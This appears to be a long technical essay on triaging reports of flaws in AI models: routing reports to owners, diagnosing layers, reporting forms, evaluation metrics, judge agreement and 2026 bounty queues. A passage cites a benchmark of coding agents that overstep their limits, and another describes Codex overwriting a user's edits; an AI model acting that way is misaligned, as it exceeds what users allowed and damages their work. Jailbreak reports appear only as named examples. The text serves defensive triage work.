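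Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. In the longer term, they want a separate organisation to grade submissions for all developers. Resilient Cyber wants the scale itself to belong to a body such as OWASP instead of the companies whose models it rates. An independent grader would still need exposure data from the developer and secure access to dangerous outputs.

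CVSS ratings are open to challenge because the individual metrics are often public, so anyone can recompute a score and see which judgement produced it. AI developers could do the same without a new institution by publishing the score on each axis, the failure rate and number of runs, and the tools they used for comparison, while keeping the prompt secret. A reader who disagreed with a CJS-0 rating could then ask for one specific test instead of questioning the company's good faith.

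## Assigning a report to the team that can fix it

A severity rating achieves little unless the report reaches someone who can fix the flaw. In large software projects, reports often go to the wrong person first. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) studied 445,000 reports from Eclipse and Mozilla. Among reports that were assigned and later verified, developers had reassigned 44% of Eclipse's and 37% of Mozilla's at least once. Each reassignment, known as a toss, took 50 days on average.

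### Learning from past fixes

Anvik, Hiew and Murphy (2006), in *Who Should Fix This Bug?*, treated assignment as text classification, with each developer as a category. They trained a standard classifier, a support vector machine, on 8,655 reports from Eclipse and 9,752 from Firefox to learn which words go with which developer. The tracker's "assigned to" field didn't reliably show who had fixed a bug, because new reports go to a default address and some are never reassigned. So they wrote rules for each project to identify the fixer, such as "whoever submitted the last approved patch fixed the bug". They also removed developers with fewer than nine recent fixes, who might have left or had too few reports to learn from.

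The program's first suggestion was suitable for 57% of Eclipse reports and 64% of Firefox reports. These figures are generous because any developer who might have had the expertise counted as suitable. On average, 10 developers per report met that standard for Eclipse and 30 for Firefox. The Firefox test also had only 22 reports.

On the compiler project gcc, precision was 6%. One developer had handled 1,394 of the reports and the next most active only 160, so the program kept suggesting the first developer. Removing that developer's reports raised precision to 30%. In a separate test on Eclipse, precision stopped improving at about 60 training reports per developer, and only 10 of gcc's 29 developers had that many. Training a separate classifier for each component raised Eclipse's precision to 86% but did not help Firefox or gcc, where developers work across more components.

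Jeong and colleagues added the history of tosses, in which one developer passes a report to another, to a text classifier's suggestions. Suppose A passes a report to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it to D, who fixes it. Their graph links A, B and C each directly to D, ignoring the stops in between. If C has passed on three reports, and D fixed two and E fixed one, the graph gives a 67% chance that C's next toss belongs to D and a 33% chance that it belongs to E. The program then goes through the developers suggested by the classifier and inserts after each one the person who most often fixes the reports that developer tosses. A list of five therefore has three names from the classifier and two from the graph.

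With one classifier, the graph raised the share of reports whose first five suggested developers included the right one from 59% to 73% for Mozilla, but only from 61% to 63% for Eclipse. Some tosses may also be poor evidence of expertise. When the researchers showed their graphs to Eclipse's developers, one replied on the eclipse-dev mailing list (2009) that many tosses might come from retired developers who gave up all their bugs on a single day.

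### Teams and language models

Companies often care more about finding the right team than the right person, because a person may be ill, busy or about to leave. In *Automated Bug Assignment*, Jonsson, Borg and colleagues (2016) tested automatic assignment to teams on more than 50,000 reports from five projects at a telecom company and an industrial automation company. They combined several classifiers and trained another program to weigh the classifiers' predictions. The combined system chose the right team for 50% to 90% of reports, depending on the project. They recommend training on at least 2,000 reports and warn that including old ones can lower accuracy.

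Ericsson turned a prototype from this line of research into an internal tool, which first assigned a report without human help in April 2019. Borg, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice*, found that it automatically assigns 30% of incoming reports with 75% accuracy, so out of 100 reports, it sends about 22 to the right team and 8 to the wrong one, and leaves 70 to people. Ericsson resolves the automatically assigned reports about 21% faster. But some reports now go straight to teams that maintain low-level modules, before anyone at a higher level has looked for the root cause.

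Newer tools use language models to read the text. Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *TriagerX*, combined two small ones with each developer's record on similar reports. A developer $d$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum \text{similarity} \times \text{points} \times e^{-\lambda t}$$

where the sum runs over everything the developer did on similar past reports and $t$ is the number of days since then. For OpenJ9, a Java project that IBM works on, a code change earns 1.5 points and a comment 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.01$, so a contribution loses half its weight in 69 days.

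In *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the assigned developer's name directly.

| Tool and project | Training reports | First name right | Right name in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, Eclipse | 165,385 | not reported | 77% (first five) |
| Jeong and colleagues, Mozilla | 345,343 | not reported | 73% (first five) |
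| Al Mamun and colleagues, OpenJ9 | 3,375 | 33% | 63% (first five) |
| Al Mamun and colleagues, TypeScript | 9,929 | 35% | 71% (first five) |
| Kiashemshaki and colleagues, Eclipse JDT | about 16,000 | 16% | 48% (first ten) |
| Kiashemshaki and colleagues, Mozilla | about 96,000 | 1% | 75% (first ten) |

The projects and lists of candidates differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the tools. The 1% in the last row is also weak evidence against language models, because that model trained for only 500 steps of eight reports each, or about 4,000 reports, which is 4% of Mozilla's training set.

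Choosing a team was again easier than choosing a person. OpenJ9 has nine components, each with its own team, and the text-reading part of TriagerX picked the right component as its first choice 78% of the time. In a trial on 80 new OpenJ9 reports, the program suggested three developers for each report, and at least one of the three later took part in 82.5% of the reports. It posted its suggestions publicly under each report, which may have prompted some of the developers to join in.

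Using a more capable model does not by itself remove the dependence on past assignments. The agents proposed in *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) would choose a developer mainly by similarity to past assignments, along with workload and project policy. A language model could also read documentation, which Siavash and colleagues list as a possible source for triage. A page that names the owner of each part of a system would help a new project with no past fixes, but only if the triager knows which part is at fault.

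### Why past fixes are a poor guide to model flaws

All these tools need many past fixes, owners who stay the same and symptoms that point to a component. A new queue of model flaw reports has few past fixes. The 200 reports from DEF CON are a tenth of the minimum that Jonsson and colleagues recommend. Many closed reports would also be useless for training. If a flaw disappears when the developer releases a new model, nobody in particular fixed it, so the program has no name to learn. Anvik and colleagues had to discard about half of Firefox's reports for a similar reason, mostly because resolutions such as WORKSFORME did not show who would have fixed the bug.

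Ownership also changes quickly. When a developer adds a classifier or replaces a model, the new owner does not appear in older reports. OpenJ9's infrastructure bugs are a close parallel, because they often go to whoever is currently working on the affected system. Report text alone was a weak predictor of who would be assigned these bugs, and using recent activity helped.

The biggest difficulty is that a flaw's symptoms may not show which team can fix it. The fix may be new training data, a classifier, a line in the system prompt, a clearer policy, a product change or a repair to the serving software. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs in four agent projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. Each bug depended both on what the model wrote and on how the harness, the program that runs the model's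 tool calls and manages its context, handled it. The same model behaviour could therefore produce different symptoms in different projects. When a model gave a tool an argument in an unexpected form, LangChain usually crashed, Gemini-CLI often retried in a loop, and CrewAI usually showed a raw error message.

People also disagreed about who should fix these bugs. Users proposed or requested a change to the harness in 66% of cases. Developers merged one in 24%, blamed the model in 15%, discussed the bug without settling where the fix belonged in 46%, and never responded in the rest. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's edits to a file. The user suggested checking the file's version before each change, but an OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The study selected bugs on the boundary between model and harness,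 which made up 8% of the actively discussed reports, so ownership is probably clearer in most other cases.

### Diagnosis by changing one layer

A developer can instead find out which layer is involved before choosing an owner. The triager reproduces the reporter's setup as closely as possible, then reruns the prompt with one layer changed at a time and compares the failure rates. The numbers below are invented, with 300 runs for each setup:

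| Setup | R1: role-play jailbreak | R5: invented citations | R6: mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the reporter used it | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| No system prompt | 39% | 12% | 2% |
| Classifier off | 42% | 30% | 2% |
| Earlier model version | 38% | 29% | 2% |
| Different serving hardware | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In R6, the earlier model fails just as often as the current one, although the reporter blames last week's update. Only changing the hardware affects the failure rate, so the report should go to the engineers who run the servers. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 for six failures in 300 runs against none in 300. However, the triager has made four comparisons, and if no layer mattered, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 19%. The hardware comparison is therefore worth repeating with fresh runs before the report is assigned. The test must also use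 the servers that handled the reporter's request, because others may not have the fault.

For R5, the triager can count an answer as a failure if it cites a case that is missing from a legal database. Removing the system prompt cuts the failure rate from 30% to 12%. Perhaps the prompt tells the assistant to support every legal claim with a case, and the model invents one when it knows none. The prompt's owner can reword that line quickly, but the remaining 12% needs a different fix. The training team could teach the model to admit that it knows no case, or the product team could add a search of real cases. Someone also has to decide whether the assistant should give legal advice. The triager should open linked tasks for these teams, because if they reassign a single report to one another, whoever fixes the prompt may close it before the rest of the problem is solved.

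None of the changes affects R1 much. The earlier model was just as vulnerable, so recent training did not cause the flaw. Turning the classifier off barely raises the failure rate, so the classifier catches almost none of these prompts. The system lacks a defence against this framing, and no layer has broken. Removing layers cannot show which team should add that defence, so the triager has to try remedies, such as a classifier trained on the framing, as in the mitigation test for duplicates. If the classifier team's fix works and is quicker, that team could take R1 first, with a linked task for the training team.

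Changing one layer at a time can miss faults that arise from a combination of layers, such as the wrongly connected safety filter at DEF CON. If no single change explains a failure, the triager can test pairs of layers. The method also requires many runs, since five setups with 300 runs each add up to 1,500 per prompt. A developer could automate the tests and use them only on master reports that are serious or that several teams have already declined. Tests with the classifier off may produce dangerous answers, so they need a restricted environment.

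### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's two periods of degraded quality show why the text of complaints can mislead. In 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problems to separate faults in a service that ran on several kinds of hardware and reached customers through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes their effects, and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* gives the dates of the repairs:

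| Fault | Effect | Repaired in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | 4th; 16th on Vertex AI; 18th on Bedrock |
| Server misconfiguration | Odd characters or broken code | 2nd |
| Compiler fault in the step that picks out likely tokens | Poorer choices of words | 4th for Haiku 3.5; 12th for Opus 3 |

Anthropic's status notice, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), lists one bug that affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and another that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Two Sonnet 4 users who complained on 30 August could therefore have been reporting different bugs. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

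A tool that grouped these complaints by wording might have put reports that "Claude has got worse" into one group and assigned them to one owner. Sorting them by model, date and access channel would have been more useful. For example, Bedrock users could still encounter the routing error two weeks after Anthropic had fixed it on its own interface. Even an outside customer could have run a rough version of the hardware test by comparing responses to the same prompt across the three services.

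The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 sounded similar, but their causes were in the product. Anthropic reports that it could immediately rule out its programming interface and the software that runs the model, which narrowed the search to Claude Code and two related products. The bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", in Anthropic's words, which a user would naturally blame on the model.

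An assignment program trained on the 2025 complaints would probably have sent the 2026 ones to the server engineers, because they had fixed the most similar problems before. Comparing the product with the same model accessed directly would have identified the right group of teams, but those teams would still have had to separate the three causes.

### Sending a report to the right organisation

The team that can fix a flaw may also work for another company. R4 describes the role-play framing on a different developer's model, and that developer needs the report. If R1's reporter used a companion app built on the model, the app's system prompt might be the cause.

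Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form, as a demonstration in summer 2026 to try to solve this problem. They compared the twelve reporting channels and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that researchers often did not know where to send a report. They also found that some developers run separate channels for different kinds of flaw, so a reporter can choose the right company but the wrong channel. Google, for example, excludes one of its four categories of prompt attack from its bug bounty and sends content violations elsewhere.

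Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because submitting the evidence could be illegal. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

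The optional fields help with diagnosis, especially the access channel, but most existing forms have no standard field for it. Without it, a recipient cannot tell whether the reporter used Claude on Anthropic's website or in Cursor, another company's programming tool. A reporter with access to both could send the same prompt through each. If the flaw appears only in Cursor, the company that makes Cursor should investigate first.

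FLARE-AI writes each report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can read it. When a reporter names a model, the software suggests sending the report to the model's developer and any relevant security bodies and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it personally. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which reduces the risk that an attacker could steal a collection of unfixed flaws. However, a working jailbreak could still leak from any recipient, so each additional one adds risk.

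CERT/CC coordinates software vulnerabilities that affect several companies, and it accepts reports about any company's system. It would be a natural recipient for R1 and R4 together, since it could contact both developers without relying on one to inform a competitor. But its form covers only vulnerabilities, so R5, which involves no attacker, would fit better in the AI Incident Database. Of the forms in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has made the flaw public or plans to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide how urgent a report is.

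Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in their release announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that only a few organisations were receiving reports through the demonstration. Security researchers had tried early versions of the form by filing flaws they had already found. Those sessions tested how easy the form was to complete, and helped remove confusing terms and add missing "unknown" options. Nobody had yet measured whether its reports reach the right team sooner or take less time to triage, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

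## How accurate triage is and how to measure it

A tool that merges, rates or forwards flaw reports will make mistakes, and the developer needs to know how many and how serious they are. Recall at $k$ measures only how often the right master report appears among the tool's first $k$ suggestions. It doesn't count reports that the tool merged wrongly, and it doesn't apply to decisions about validity, severity or ownership.

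### Scoring a grouping

Suppose that R1, R2 and R4 belong together because they share the role-play framing, and that R3, the homework request, is a separate problem. Tool A compares hashes of the prompts, so it groups R1 with R4 and leaves R2 and R3 ungrouped. Tool B puts all four reports in one group.

Pairwise scores are based on every possible pair of reports. Precision is the share of the pairs joined by a tool that belong together, and recall is the share of the pairs belonging together that the tool joined. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Four reports make six pairs, and three of these belong together (R1–R2, R1–R4 and R2–R4). Tool A joins one of those three and no others, while Tool B joins all six pairs.

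B-cubed scores start from single reports instead. If $G_i$ is the group in which the tool put report $i$ and $T_i$ is the group to which it really belongs, both including the report itself, then

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{|G_i \cap T_i|}{|G_i|}, \qquad \text{recall}_i = \frac{|G_i \cap T_i|}{|T_i|}$$

and the tool's scores are the averages over all reports. For example, Tool A put R1 in a group of two, both correct, but R1's true group has three members, so R1 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

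| | Tool A: {R1, R4}, {R2}, {R3} | Tool B: {R1, R2, R3, R4} |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 100% | 50% |
| Pairwise recall | 33% | 100% |
| Pairwise F1 | 50% | 67% |
| B-cubed precision | 100% | 63% |
| B-cubed recall | 67% | 100% |
| B-cubed F1 | 80% | 77% |

Tool B scores higher on pairwise F1, and Tool A scores higher on B-cubed F1. Tool A gets no pairwise credit for leaving R3 on its own, because R3 belongs to no true pair. Pairwise scores also depend heavily on large groups. A hundred copies of one popular jailbreak make 4,950 pairs, so a tool that groups them correctly can score well even if it confuses most of the rarer flaws. B-cubed gives each report equal weight, which suits a triager better, but it ignores severity, so a hidden weapons jailbreak counts the same as a hidden spelling complaint.

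### Agreement beyond chance

The usual check on validity and severity ratings is whether two triagers, or a triager and a tool, give the same answer. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one answer is rare. Suppose two triagers each mark 5 of 100 reports as severe, but only 2 reports are marked severe by both. They still agree on 94 reports, mostly because both call nearly everything minor.

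Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both people labelled at random but kept their own proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here $P_e$ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. If each triager had marked 50 reports as severe and still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88.

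Kappa can be low because the flaw being labeled is rare, even if no rater is guessing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas between one judge model and human annotators that range from 0.85 for one type of violation to about zero for two others. Violations were so rare that a few disagreements could bring kappa to about zero despite high raw agreement. A developer should therefore publish the four counts used to calculate kappa along with kappa itself.

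Severity levels have an order, so a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less, suits them better. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used one to compare experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. The experts ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second in the incident data. Incident collections overrepresent harms that people notice, so they aren't a neutral standard either. Still, a tool trained only on security experts' ratings might rank invented citations like R5's too low.

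### What a wrong merge costs

A false split wastes a triager's time on a problem the team already knows about. According to *Agents vs. agents*, the software company Elastic's account of its own bug bounty, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. A false merge usually does about as little harm, but occasionally it hides a severe flaw under a minor one. If one wrongly merged report in 20 describes a severe flaw, and the harm from overlooking it is equivalent to 2,000 hours of work, the average harm from a false merge is equivalent to 100 hours.

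The table shows how this affects the choice of a similarity threshold. The error counts are invented, and a false split costs one hour.

| Threshold | False splits | False merges | Total cost if a merge costs 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20 | 30 | **50** | 320 | 3,020 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 8 | 68 | **140** | 860 |
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 151 | 160 | **250** |

The best threshold is higher when a false merge wastes more time. If each one wastes 100 hours, raising the threshold to avoid 29 false merges is worthwhile even though it adds 130 false splits.

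The same reasoning gives a rule for a single pair. Let $q$ be the probability that two reports are duplicates, $C_M$ the cost of a false merge and $C_S$ the cost of a false split. Merging has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_M$ and keeping the reports apart has one of $qC_S$, so merging is cheaper only if

$$q > \frac{C_M}{C_M + C_S}$$

If a wrong merge does as much harm as a missed duplicate, the developer should merge two reports when they are more than 50% likely to be duplicates. The threshold rises to 91% if a wrong merge does ten times as much harm and to 99% if it does a hundred times as much. To estimate this probability from cosine similarity, the developer has to check what share of past pairs with that similarity were duplicates, because a similarity of 0.99 doesn't mean a 99% probability.

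A triager can also reduce the harm from false merges. If the team reruns every merged report after fixing the flaw in the master report, it will find the flaw that a false merge hid, and the merge will only have delayed its discovery. Rating severity before looking for duplicates also helps, because the triager can then require stronger evidence before merging a report that seems severe.

### Labels that are wrong or missing

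All these scores compare a tool's output with people's labels. Besides rating severity inconsistently, people often label reports as bugs when they are not. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reread more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects and found that about a third of those filed as bugs were something else, such as feature requests or documentation changes. A tool that classified every report correctly would therefore have agreed with only about two thirds of the "bug" labels.

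More generally, if a share $e$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong and a tool with true accuracy $a$ makes unrelated mistakes, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect tool scores 90% and a tool that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A score above 90% would be suspicious, because the tool may have learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

Another problem is that many duplicate labels are missing. Suppose a tracker contains 100 duplicates and triagers have marked 70 of them. A tool finds 56 of the marked duplicates and 12 of the unmarked ones, and wrongly flags 10 other reports. Its measured precision is 72% (56 of 78), but its true precision is 87% (68 of 78). Its measured recall is 80% (56 of 70), but its true recall is 68%. Measured recall is too high here because the duplicates that triagers missed are also harder for the tool to find.

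Even careful teams miss duplicates. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports them to each project's maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the published totals fell between October and November, partly because many findings it had already reported turned out to duplicate its other findings. These findings included technical details and a location in the code, which flaw reports about models lack.

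### Judges compared with human experts

A judge model often makes the first triage decision by labelling the reporter's transcript as harmful or acceptable. On some material, judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judge models and three people rated a balanced sample of 80 examples. On the tested models' final answers, kappa between judges and people was 0.74. The judges' severity scores correlated at 0.82 with people's, while people's scores correlated at 0.78 with one another's.

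How often people agree with a judge also depends on the question. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked its judges on answers chosen to be difficult. The researchers agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer fulfilled a dangerous request (kappa 0.82), but only 79% of the time on whether the model had refused a harmless request (kappa 0.58).

Judges do worse in some specialist subjects. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety assessed 50 conversations in which a program pressed a model for dangerous help. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.71, but with the judge, GPT-4o mini, at only 0.52. The judge rated the models' resistance 24 points too high on a 100-point scale and was most lenient on the conversations the experts considered least safe. GPT-4o mini is an old, small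 model, so a current one may do better.

Jin and colleagues argue that a judge cannot agree with the experts' consensus more closely than the experts agree with each other. The correlations in *Chain of Risk* suggest that this limit is not strict. A judge without any one person's quirks can agree with each person more closely than they agree with one another, although no judge can agree with every expert where the experts disagree.

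A single average can hide a judge's weaknesses, as two studies of mental health conversations show. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of counselling replies, yet kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than the best single judge. Kappa varied by criterion, from 0.34 for embellishment to 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. A judge that handles violent text well may therefore be a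 bad choice for assessing a report of harmful legal advice.

The worst results come from jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that four open models gave to attacks and that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the labelling rules counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked. Four other automatic judges, tested on a balanced subset of these answers, did only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

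This was a hard test, because one judge had already wrongly labelled every harmless answer in it as harmful. Some of these answers came from an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. The judges were also older, specialised models. But a triage queue is selected in a similar way, since each report contains an output that a person or a judge already considered harmful. Good results on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence that a judge can sort such a queue.

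### Bounty queues in 2026

Triage queues in real use provide evidence on a larger scale, although almost all of it concerns software vulnerabilities. Lee (2026), who runs triage operations at the bounty platform HackerOne, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the platform received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lee dates the start of the AI-driven surge to February.

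Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, guidance for the people who triage Chrome's security bugs, lists signs that an AI-written report is worthless, such as functions that don't exist, irrelevant references to known vulnerabilities, and long accounts of impact without a working example. It says triagers should skip the prose, look for a plausible demonstration or crash trace, and close the report if it has neither. A report isn't invalid just because someone used AI to write it.

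A rule like this would work less well for model flaws, because it would also close R1, R5 and probably R6. If a suspicious report contains a prompt, the triager can skip the prose and resend the prompt repeatedly.

Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Rejecting all reports prevents false alarms but also misses every valid report. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), the pause doesn't cover reports about the software supply chain, and flaws closely linked to Google's AI products go to a separate programme. The pause therefore doesn't show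 that reports about models have become unmanageable.

Most bounty operators have automated more of the work instead. Lee reports that HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates at least as accurately as human analysts. This is the vendor's claim, and Lee gives no error rates. A person reviews a closed report if the reporter comments on it or the customer reopens it, so wrong closures that nobody disputes may go uncounted. Checking 300 randomly chosen closures would give better evidence. If all 300 were correct, the error rate would probably be below 1%.

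HackerOne's figures for its duplicate finder have a similar gap. Pearson and Russchen, in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, report "80–95% positive recommendation accuracy" and say the median time per report fell from 94 to 62 seconds. This accuracy seems to mean precision, but they give no figure for recall, so a reader can't tell how many duplicates the tool missed.

Elastic's bug bounty received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Its triage agent, built on Claude, agreed with staff on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. The agent rejects about 70% of reports after its first analysis. If staff reject the same share, rejecting every report would give about 70% agreement, and the agent's kappa would be about 0.64. On a sample of 300 reports that Elastic used to improve the agent's rules, precision rose from 52% to 68%. After that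 improvement, staff had still rejected about a third of the reports that the agent would have accepted.

Those rules also drew on Elastic's whole history of 3,317 reports, so the 764 were probably not new material. When Elastic ran the agent on the full history, it found failures in specific categories that the small sample had missed. The agent was too strict about one common type of web vulnerability and too lenient about another. Elastic says results on new reports will matter more, and it leaves every final decision to a person.

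In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, a post for the software company Splunk, Nitu describes being asked whether a similar system could promise "99% confidence". Nitu asked in reply what the figure would measure. It could mean agreement with a reviewer, correct verdicts on a test set or the model's rating of its own answer.

Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from its vulnerability search by 2 November and confirmed 6,009 of them, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The firms had reviewed about 17% of the 37,966 candidates Claude produced. The programme prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so the rate may differ for the rest. The 6,009 also include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate is strong evidence that most of the reviewed findings were real, but it doesn't measure whether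 they were new or important.

The evidence on severity is less favourable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares published severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the result is consistent with the overrating reported in *Narratives Mislead*.

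Maintainers can also disagree with a tool's findings about which flaws are real. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* describes a scan of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, by Anthropic's Mythos model. The scan labeled five vulnerabilities "confirmed", and curl's developers accepted one, of low severity. Five findings from one mature project are weak evidence of how often maintainers reject such findings overall.

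The 94.2% is at best a rough upper limit for model flaws, because checking a report like R3 requires repeated runs, a judge and a policy, all of which add errors.

### A test for model flaw triage

A developer with 600 closed flaw reports could tune its triage tool on the oldest 400 and test it on the newest 200. With a random split, the tool could learn the names of techniques from reports that arrived after the one it is handling. For each test report, the tool should search only earlier reports, with their fields as they stood when that report arrived.

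The developer then plants 40 duplicates, because the tracker's own duplicate labels are incomplete. To make each one, someone rewords an earlier report, translates its prompt or changes the request while keeping the technique, then checks that the new prompt still triggers the flaw. Several people should do this, since embeddings tend to group prompts by author. The developer should also plant 40 lookalikes, which share a topic with an earlier report but use a different technique, as R3 does with R1, to measure how often the tool wrongly merges reports. If the tool finds 32 of the 40 planted duplicates, its recall on them is 80%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 90%.

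Two people label the 280 reports for validity, severity and owner without seeing the tool's answers or each other's. The reports make 39,060 pairs, too many to check for duplicates, so the labellers check only the first ten candidates from each tool in the comparison, shuffled together. The developer calculates kappa for each decision, and a third person settles the disagreements.

These labels are still opinions about which reports describe the same problem. Engineers can run the mitigation test for duplicates on about 20 pairs, including all the planted duplicates that the labellers rejected and some pairs on which they agreed. They should decide beforehand how much the failure rate must fall for a pair to count as duplicates, such as 90%.

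The developer should run the tool at least five times on the whole set, with the candidates in a different order each time, and count the reports whose outcome changes. The developer should also run the prompts repeatedly and have a person check a sample of the answers that the judge accepts as well as those it flags.

Accuracy should be reported separately for each severity class, because a triage process could be 95% accurate overall and still lose every severe report. As with clean runs of a prompt, ten severe reports handled without a mistake prove little. It takes 59 without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, so the developer may have to plant some severe reports as well.

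A plain keyword search should go through the same test, since REP, which relies mostly on shared words, outperformed newer neural tools on most projects in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. If the search finds 30 of the 40 planted duplicates and the new tool finds 32, the difference could easily be chance, and the search needs less computing power.
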